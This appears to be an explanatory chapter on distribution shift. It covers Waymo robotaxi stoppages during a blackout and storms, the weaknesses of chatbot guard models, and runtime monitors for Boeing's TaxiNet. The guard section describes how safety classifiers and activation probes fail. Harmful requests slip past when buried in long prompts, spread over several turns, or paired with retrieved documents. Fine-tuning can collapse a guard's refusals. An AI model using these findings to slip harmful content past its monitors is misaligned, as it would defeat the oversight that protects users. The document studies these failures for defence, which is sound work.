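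City officials said at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA's summary. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo apologised for the communication failures.

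### How one shift overloads a shared fallback

According to its letter, Waymo plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day, and from expected mileage. This works well as long as the cars' difficulties are mostly unrelated. For illustration, suppose that 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes on average, or 100 a minute in total. Seventy agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. If the requests are independent, demand would exceed 140 by chance in about one minute a week or less.

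A blackout makes hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time. If 800 of the 3,000 cars start asking every six minutes instead of every 30, the total rises to about 200 a minute, although nothing has changed for the rest of the fleet. The agents then fall behind by 60 requests every minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
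| 1 | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

If requests then fell back to 100 a minute, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. These rates are invented because Waymo does not publish the real ones. The table is also based on a constant rate of requests. In practice, a waiting car doesn't send a new request, which slows the backlog's growth, but it may also block other robotaxis, which then need help.

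Research on call centres for driverless cars had pointed to this weakness years earlier. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) found that the size of each batch of requests affects such a centre more than the average rate at which requests arrive. The paper suggests that the same may apply when requests arrive in rapid bursts.

Improving the cars can make an overload worse if the company reduces its staff to match. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that staffing levels will change accordingly. Suppose the cars in the example improve until they send half as many requests on ordinary days, and Waymo halves the number of agents to 35. Ordinary service is as quick as before. But if a blackout still makes 800 cars each send a request every six minutes, the agents receive about 170 requests a minute and can answer only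 70. The backlog then grows by 100 requests a minute instead of 60, so the system does worse on Q even though the model does better on P.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two remedies. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests.

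The alert is a detector in a layer outside the car. It has an advantage over a detector inside one vehicle because 200 cars having trouble with the same thing is strong evidence of a shift, while a single car having trouble is normal. The blackout marking is a scaffold that gives the driving software information its sensors may miss. It also raises coverage, because the cars request confirmation at fewer dark signals.

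Waymo has not said whether it also retrained any of the neural networks in its cars. Its 2025 post mentions fleet-wide updates, and SFCTA's summary of the hearing mentions adjustments to the automated driving system. Either could mean new weights or a changed rule about when a car requests help. As far as the public record shows, the fix changed the layers around the model, and there is no evidence that the model itself became better at interpreting an intersection without power.

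The safety of higher coverage depends on how often agents stopped cars from making mistakes. Removing most of the confirmations would save a lot of time and reduce safety only slightly if agents approved nearly every crossing. But if they stopped one bad crossing in every hundred, 7,000 unconfirmed crossings would include 70 bad ones. Waymo has not published this rate, and it cannot be calculated from the 7,000 crossings on 20 December because they may include some that agents had confirmed.

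### Fireworks and floods

Two later disruptions had different causes, so they don't directly test the blackout update, but they show other problems that can leave robotaxis stuck in the street.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge after a fireworks show. Much of this was ordinary congestion. The bridge was closed, large crowds were leaving, and human drivers also sat in traffic for hours. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo cited unplanned road closures and that several cars ran out of battery power and needed towing. A car can run out of power in a two-hour traffic jam even if it recognises everything around it correctly.

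Other events that night look more like distribution shift. One robotaxi with passengers drove over a lit firework in an intersection, and an empty one caught fire after driving into another firework. Burning fireworks in the road are probably rare in training data. Neither car stayed back, so the larger problem may have been too little caution, as when Tesla's detector missed poor visibility.

SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes an incident that is harder to classify. A disabled Waymo stopped in the street, and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving around it. In heavy traffic, a stationary car ahead is usually part of the queue, so waiting is normally right. Human drivers were also slow to realise that these cars were not going to move, but they worked it out one by one and overtook. The robotaxis,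 which run the same software, apparently all kept making the same mistake.

Remote help may also have failed on 4 July. Many people in the area lost phone service. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. His explanation is plausible, but Waymo has released no figures for requests or response times that night, so we cannot tell whether the assistants were overloaded again.

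The floods of 18 November 2026 are a clearer case of distribution shift. Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, almost as much as it normally gets in all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance and suspended service at about 11 am, but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger described half an hour of failed attempts before staff remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane.

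Five stuck cars are far too few to overload 70 agents, although other cars may have been sending requests for help at the same time. The half-hour delay suggests another weakness of falling back on a human, who may not know what to do either. An agent looking through a car's cameras may struggle to judge the water's depth.

Earlier that year, in April, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and began to restrict driving in areas at risk of flash floods, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). It also issued a software update, but a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

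When more storms approached San Francisco, Waymo paused its service at 4 am on 23 November, before the expected flooding (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). A weather forecast is a good detector for this purpose because it does not depend on the car's sensors and gives hours of warning, unlike a substation fire or an earthquake. The cars can park at a depot before any of them reaches deep water. However, pausing the service reduces coverage to zero, so riders have to find another way home in a storm.

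### More human help or less

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised NHTSA, thinks the blackout showed a need for federal rules on remote operations. In a Cyprus Mail article, she argues that remote staff are there to handle situations the automated system cannot, so companies must have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. There are currently no federal standards for remote assistance. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their cars receive human help, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

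Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He told the *Chronicle* that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra layer of confirmation, and he told CBS News that less human interference would make things safer. Agents do make mistakes, and Markey's office cites an incident from a federal investigation in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an agent.

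For dark traffic signals, the evidence favours Riggs, though not conclusively. The cars already had a sensible rule for these intersections and handled them for several hours before the surge, and Waymo's remedy was to have the cars send fewer requests. His argument is weaker for floods and fireworks, where cars have driven into danger without enough caution.

Cummings's proposal is limited by the number of people it would require. If all 829 cars in the blackout had asked for help within the same minute, Waymo would have needed about 415 agents to answer them within that minute, at 30 seconds per car. That is six times the usual number for the whole fleet. Backup staff could shorten a surge, and Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its ability to add them, but did not say how many more it could add. A large enough emergency will still exceed any staff a company can afford, so what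 a car does while it waits also matters.

Stopping is usually safe for a single car, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone and other drivers can go around it. But if several cars stop at neighbouring intersections, each to avoid a small risk of collision, together they can block an ambulance's route. Testing one car at a time would miss this danger, because each car behaves cautiously.

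A better fallback would first move the car out of traffic. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Similarly, according to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the blackout, however, cars with a working connection waited at intersections for a reply. A connection to an overloaded fallback may therefore have been worse than no connection. It could help if a car that had waited a minute for an agent acted as though it had lost its connection, although in gridlock it might find nowhere to pull over.

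CBS News attributes the stoppages to lost mobile service, and Riggs blames a regulatory requirement that the cars have a connection. Waymo's filing mentions no lost connections. Some cars may have lost contact, but many must still have been connected to produce the surge of requests that Waymo describes.

### Beside the crash record

Waymo still has a strong record on crashes. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than people driving the same distance in the same areas. In San Francisco, they had 0.02 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.39 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and published the data for others to check.

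However, these rates include only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes does not affect them. They are also averages over mostly ordinary driving. Even if each of the 829 cars had driven 100 miles in the blackout, the total would be about 0.1% of Waymo's miles in the Bay Area. Human drivers would average only 0.03 serious crashes over that distance, so a day without one would be almost no evidence of how safely the cars drive when the signals are dark.

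Long stops per mile would be a more useful measure of the harm to traffic. Waymo reports stoppages to the state commission every quarter but claims confidentiality for those reports. It voluntarily made an exception for the figure of 1,593. Without figures for other days, outsiders cannot compare the blackout with an ordinary Saturday.

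## Guard models that meet unfamiliar inputs

Waymo's remote agents fell behind when hundreds of cars requested help at once. Software checkers are easier to add than people when demand surges, so companies that run chatbots use them to screen far more messages than people could read. Many of these checkers are guard models, which are neural networks that label another model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. Developers train a guard on examples, as they do the main model, so the guard is also less reliable on inputs unlike those examples.

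### Where a guard sits and how it learns

An input guard takes the user's message x and returns a verdict, safe or unsafe, before the main model f runs. An output guard takes the message together with the main model's answer, and returns a verdict before the answer reaches the user:

input verdict = g_in(x)

output verdict = g_out(x, f(x))

The surrounding program then passes the message on, blocks it or escalates it. An output guard has more information than an input guard, because a vague question about household chemicals may look harmless until the answer explains how to make a poison. But by then the company has already paid to generate the answer. Unlike a score based on the main model's own confidence, a guard's verdict comes from a separate set of weights that somebody has to train.

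A recent example is LR-Guard, an input guard that Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion weights. They froze those weights and added a much smaller set of adjustable ones. The training examples are prompts with a label, safe or unsafe, and the basic loss for each prompt is

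loss = −log(probability that the guard gives to the correct label)

The loss on an unsafe prompt is 0.11 if the guard gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, and 2.30 if the guard gives it 10%. LR-Guard also learns to imitate a slower guard that writes out the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt, the best case for a harmful one, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard does the equivalent work without writing it out, which makes it about 19 times as fast.

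### How a guard's score falls on other prompts

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-Guard, each on a different public set of labelled prompts, and tested every version on all three. The scores are F1 scores for the unsafe class:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is an unsafe prompt that the guard flags, and a perfect guard scores 100.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
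|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.00 | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 | 88.87 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | 83.69 |

The version trained on WildGuardMix (middle row) scored 88.87 on new prompts from the same dataset. It scored 6.6 points lower on AEGIS 2.0 and 19.6 points lower on ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot. The slower guard, trained on the same data, fell similarly, from 89.10 to 67.98 on ToxicChat, so the faster method did not cause the drop.

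Part of a drop like this can occur because the F1 score depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On 1,000 prompts, half of them unsafe, it has 450 hits, 25 false alarms and 50 misses, for an F1 of 92. If only 100 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it has 90 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses, for an F1 of 77. The guard's error rates are the same in both cases, so this is a pure label shift.

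Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem, because every version faces the same prompts. On ToxicChat, the version trained on that dataset scored 83.69 and the other two about 70, so training on matching data added about 14 points. Some of that gap may reflect different rules for what counts as unsafe rather than unfamiliar wording, but a company that installs a ready-made guard can face both problems.

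A guard model can also score highly because the test is too small to reveal its errors. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxicity classifiers and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The best, based on Llama-3.1-8B, caught all 100 harmful records and had an F1 of 98.5. They then used formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of testing, to check whether the classifiers would flag everything in a region of harmful inputs.

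They applied it only to the classifier's last step. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of numbers x_1, …, x_d, and it computes

z = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b

A higher z means a higher toxicity score. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the lists of numbers for 10,000 known harmful records, so that each x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. The lowest z in a box is found by setting x_i to l_i wherever w_i is positive and to u_i wherever it is negative. If even that point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags the whole box. For all three classifiers, every box contained at least one point that the classifier would not flag.

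This result is weaker than it sounds because a box around a cloud of points has corners far from any of them, and real text may never land there. The method also cannot turn a failing point back into words. A more useful finding is that the classifiers gave some of the harmful records inside the boxes toxicity scores of 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. One such record is enough to make its box fail. These low scores are consistent with the perfect score on 100 harmful records, since a classifier that misses 3% of harmful text, or about 300 records in 10,000, would still catch 100 in a row about one time in 20.

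### Harmless documents in the guard's input

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and paste the results next to the user's question so the main model can answer from them. This scaffold, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can improve the answers. It also changes the guard model's input if the program sends the guard the retrieved text along with the question.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of added passages on five guards. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job, and two were general language models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, instructed to act as guards. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The passages were harmless and the query was the same, so a robust guard would have given the same verdict with and without them.

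| | Verdicts that changed, average | Range across the five guards |
|---|---|---|
| Input guards | 10.9% | 3% to 24% |
| Output guards | 8.4% | 5% to 15% |

For the output test, the main model's answer stayed fixed, and only the documents shown to the guard changed.

A changed verdict can correct an earlier mistake. But all of these queries were harmful, and the share that the input guards passed as safe rose by 7.3 points on average, so about 9.1% of the verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and only about 1.8% changed the other way. On harmless queries, about 14% of the input guards' verdicts changed. Those queries came from benchmarks designed to provoke needless refusals, so they were probably closer to the borderline than ordinary messages.

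A single document was enough to cause most of the effect. Passages relevant to the query usually disrupted the guards more than random passages did, perhaps because they are harder to separate from the query itself. Newer guards were not reliably better. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three, changed its input verdicts on harmful queries most often, but changed its output verdicts least often.

She et al. tried two simple remedies. Telling the guard to ignore the documents helped somewhat, and more reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Engineers could instead send the guard only the user's query and the answer, which removes this shift. But the guard could not then check the documents, which matters if the collection includes harmful material.

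### Why two layers may not multiply their protection

An output guard matters most when the main model has made an error. As with Tesla's driving network and its detector, the share of cases where the model makes an error and the guard misses it is the model's error rate times the guard's miss rate on those errors.

Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs and its guard misses 5% of those errors. Errors then get past the guard on 0.1% of inputs. If distribution shift raises the model's error rate to 10% and the guard's miss rate to 50%, errors get past the guard on 5% of inputs. That is fifty times as many, because the model's error rate has grown fivefold and the guard's miss rate tenfold.

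The multiplication is always valid, but the result can be wrong if the miss rate was measured on familiar inputs or on errors that the main model would never make. A mixture of familiar and shifted inputs can hide the problem. If 5% of messages are shifted in this example, 0.345% of all messages end in a harmful answer that gets through, and almost three quarters of these come from the shifted 5%. An engineer who averaged each layer's figures over all traffic and then multiplied them would predict 0.174%, about half the true rate. This can happen even if the guard and the model have no flaw in common, as long as they find the same inputs hard.

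Engineers met the same difficulty decades ago with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. The calculations behind it assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile and had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

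Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The programmers worked separately but made similar mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

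The experiment used one small programming problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, but not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson disputed their account of it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

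Language models have more in common than those students did, since many of them learn from similar web text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

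Simple agreement is a misleading measure, because two good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. One standard measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results matched on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the models' probabilities. They also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

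Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model actually scored higher, at 51% compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

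*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These studies tested models on exam questions rather than on judging harmful text, and some of the agreement surely comes from wrong options that look plausible. They also do not measure how often a guard misses the errors of the model it protects. They do show that having a guard from a different company is weak evidence that its errors are independent of the model's. A fixed rule that limits an agent's actions does not have a language model's misconceptions, but it cannot distinguish a safe medical explanation from a dangerous one.

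### Guards that use the main model's activations

Guards have two advantages that a comparison of exam answers does not measure. Developers can retrain them without changing the main model, and a guard can use the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing a text. A small classifier that works on these numbers is called an activation probe. It adds very little computation because the main model computes the activations anyway.

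Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind gives every token, a word or piece of a word, a score based on its activations, and then averages the scores:

probe score = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is learned in training. Averaging the scores can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and harmless tokens score −1 each. The request alone averages 5, but in an otherwise harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is about −1, so the probe lets it through.

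Taking the highest score instead of the average would keep the 5, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a token with a misleadingly high score. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and taking the highest of those averages. They trained this version without any long prompts.

| Guard | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
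|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Selected probe, with ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to act as a guard | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% |

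The new design eliminated the performance gap between long and short requests, and the selected probe missed a smaller share of long harmful requests than of short ones. Training on long prompts worked equally well but cost 22 times as much, so the better design saved money without requiring more varied data.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. A harmful request that stands out in a long prompt may give a single ten-token window a high score, but a harmful purpose that emerges gradually may not be concentrated in any one window.

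A probe can also pass its uncertain cases to a language model. When the selected probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either one alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that the two guards' errors only partly overlap, so a second layer can be well worth having even if it isn't independent of the first.

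Google used these findings when it added probes to public versions of Gemini. The probes still depend on the main model's activations. If an unfamiliar kind of request leaves no distinctive trace there, even a well-designed probe cannot detect it. Retraining the main model may also change the activations, and the developer would then have to check the probe again and perhaps retrain it.

### Retraining the guard, and what it can break

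The other advantage, fast retraining, is clearest in work on input formats. A guard trained on single prompts may fail when the same harm appears in the log of an agent's actions. To address this, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each one in several formats, including a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They used these versions to train a guard with only 600 million weights, starting from the existing guard Qwen3Guard. The new guard is a separate network and does not use the main model's activations.

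Training combined the usual loss on labels with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the guard's representations of the same case in different formats, and a penalty for unjustified confidence. The table gives F1 scores on three benchmarks with formats or rules not in the training data.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard | Retrained with the label loss only | Full UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, logs of agents' actions | 9.83 | 46.67 | 66.40 |
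| PolicyGuardBench, behaviour under a stated policy | 4.26 | 55.02 | 64.78 |
| DynaBench, behaviour under user-written policies | 56.67 | 65.50 | 74.93 |

The guard's average score on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points, so it kept its old ability. Training with the label loss alone produced about 71% of the average gain. Most of the gain probably came from varied training data, as it did for CLIP, and the rest came from the two extra losses.

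The confidence penalty helps systems that escalate uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. With the penalty, the guard could handle 73% to 78% of cases without escalation, compared with 34% to 42% otherwise.

Pham and colleagues claim better performance across formats, but not on new kinds of harm. The training data included agent logs, so ATBench was a familiar kind of input with new details. The model also made many mistakes on ATBench, where it scored 66, although GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, scored about the same.

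Retraining can also damage a guard. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own business. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by keyword.

| Guard | Refusals before | After harmless fine-tuning | With a protective penalty |
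|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The penalty discourages changes to the internal activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It helped all three guards, and in a broader test, WildGuard fine-tuned with the penalty gave fewer harmful responses than it did before any fine-tuning.

Granite Guardian's collapse may not be typical of what companies would experience. After fine-tuning, none of its answers could be classified, and the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to zero. That looks more like a network that had stopped working than a guard that had become too lenient, and even a brief test would reveal it. Refusal counts are also a poor measure of how well a guard does its job, which is to label text. Llama Guard 3 "refused" only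 one prompt in 20 even before it was modified. A company would more sensibly fine-tune a guard on labelled examples from its own business, which the experiment did not test.

WildGuard lost six of its seven refusals even though one of the measures of how well its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly. A developer who retrains a guard for one shift therefore has to repeat the tests that the old version passed and check the retrained guard's actual verdicts. Testing for harmful answers that get through also requires the main model's own errors under the new conditions. If the company adds document search in June, a test set from May won't include the main model's new mistakes or the longer inputs in which the guard now has to catch them.

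## Layers that give guarantees: an aircraft on the runway and a tool-using assistant

A guard model needs new tests after every retraining because its outputs depend on learned weights. Other layers enforce a rule so simple that engineers can prove what it prevents. That proof can hold whatever the model does, even on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Engineers have built such layers around TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway, and around assistants that use language models to send email and move money.

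### How TaxiNet failed

TaxiNet receives pictures from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. It uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading angle. A conventional program then uses the estimates to steer.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in about 4,000 flight simulator runs of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. TaxiNet had ten seconds to bring the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to keep it there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

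TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, its performance swung up and down as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The swings disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered off where another runway crossed its own and hid the markings. To find the faulty component, the researchers repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of TaxiNet's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so all the failures came from TaxiNet.

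The team then retrained the network on new simulated images.

| Network | Runs that reached and held the centreline | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining changed the model itself and removed most of its errors, largely because it made the test conditions familiar. The new training images came from the same range of weather and times of day as the tests. Even the best version left the runway about once in 200 runs, and Fremont and colleagues state that its performance is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

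### A switch that acts while the aircraft can still stop

Runtime assurance starts from the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, and has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
- a trusted controller, which is simpler and may do no more than stop the vehicle
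- a monitor, which measures whether the vehicle is still safe
- a switching rule, which hands control to the trusted controller while it can still prevent harm

For TaxiNet, the untrusted controller is the network with its steering program, and the trusted one can apply the brakes. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. If the rule waited until the aircraft was 8 metres away, braking would come too late, because the aircraft keeps drifting outwards as it slows. The rule therefore has to add up everything that could still go wrong:

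brake if d + e + s × sin θ ≥ 8 metres

Here d is the monitor's estimate of the distance from the centreline, e is the largest error in that estimate, s is the distance the aircraft needs to stop, and θ is the largest angle at which it can head away from the centreline. As in the Tesla example, s = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes work, and a is the braking rate. At a fixed speed everything except d is constant, so the rule becomes a single limit on d.

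Illustrative values are an error of 1 metre, an angle of 5 degrees, a delay of half a second (including the time between checks) and braking that reduces speed by 2.5 metres per second every second.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways drift while stopping | Brake when d reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 0.7 m | 6.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 2.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 90 m | 7.8 m | No safe limit |

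At 10 metres per second, an aircraft that brakes when it is 4.8 metres from the centreline stops within 8 metres of it, however badly the network was steering. At 20 metres per second, no braking limit works, because even an aircraft that the monitor estimates to be on the centreline might leave the runway before it stopped.

The rule does not depend on the network's accuracy, so a strange shadow cannot break the guarantee. But it does depend on constants that describe physical conditions, such as the braking rate, and those conditions can change. If ice reduces the braking rate from 2.5 to 1, an aircraft that brakes at 4.8 metres could end up 10.6 metres from the centreline. Engineers can choose cautious values for an icy runway, but the aircraft will then brake earlier on a dry one.

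### What the monitors prevented, and at what cost

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a layer of this kind that Collins Aerospace and its partners built for Boeing's taxiing system. Its three commands are normal, slow and halt. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. In the example above, slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second moves the braking limit from 4.8 metres to 6.3.

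The layer uses one of three estimates of the aircraft's position, and its first choice is one calculated from GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, it uses conventional software that looks for the centreline's edges in an image. If both fail, it works out the position from the aircraft's measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. A separate monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, but the layer uses the result only to decide when to resume after slowing or halting. If this monitor is unreliable, the aircraft could restart too soon, but the position monitors could still stop it.

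To create a shift, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many runs the layer interrupted or how many interruptions were unnecessary.

Judging by the simulator results, a layer around the original TaxiNet would have had to intervene in at least the 9.1% of runs that left the runway. Because it has to act early, it would also have interrupted some runs that would have recovered. The worse the network gets under shift, the more often the aircraft stops, and a stopped aircraft blocks the runway for the next one to land. The guarantee thus keeps the error low by letting coverage fall.

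Other designs interrupt less often but give weaker guarantees. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a guard that checks TaxiNet's neurons for patterns associated with large errors. It rejected 17.9% of 11,108 images. The heading category was correct for 70% of all the images and 76% of those the guard accepted. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts only after several rejections in a row. The calculated chance of aborting was very small, as we would expect if rejections are independent, since ten in a row would then occur about once in 30 million attempts.

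However, pictures taken moments apart show the same sun and shadow. If a low sun made the guard reject 90% of pictures, ten rejections in a row would occur 35% of the time even if the rejections were independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no distribution shift, so it does not cover this case.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, instead trained a monitor to predict trouble from the surroundings. They labelled 500 simulations and fitted a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. The monitor correctly flagged TaxiNet as unreliable on clear afternoons. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. Once the researchers added skid marks to the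 monitor's inputs, it switched control to a stand-in for a human pilot, which steered the aircraft back to the centre.

The designers of a GPS monitor would not have needed to anticipate skid marks, because the monitor measures the aircraft's position regardless of what caused it. The camera-based backup in Cofer's design might well have failed there, since it looks for the same hidden line. Torfah and colleagues also suggest that a monitor should avoid relying on the network's images or output.

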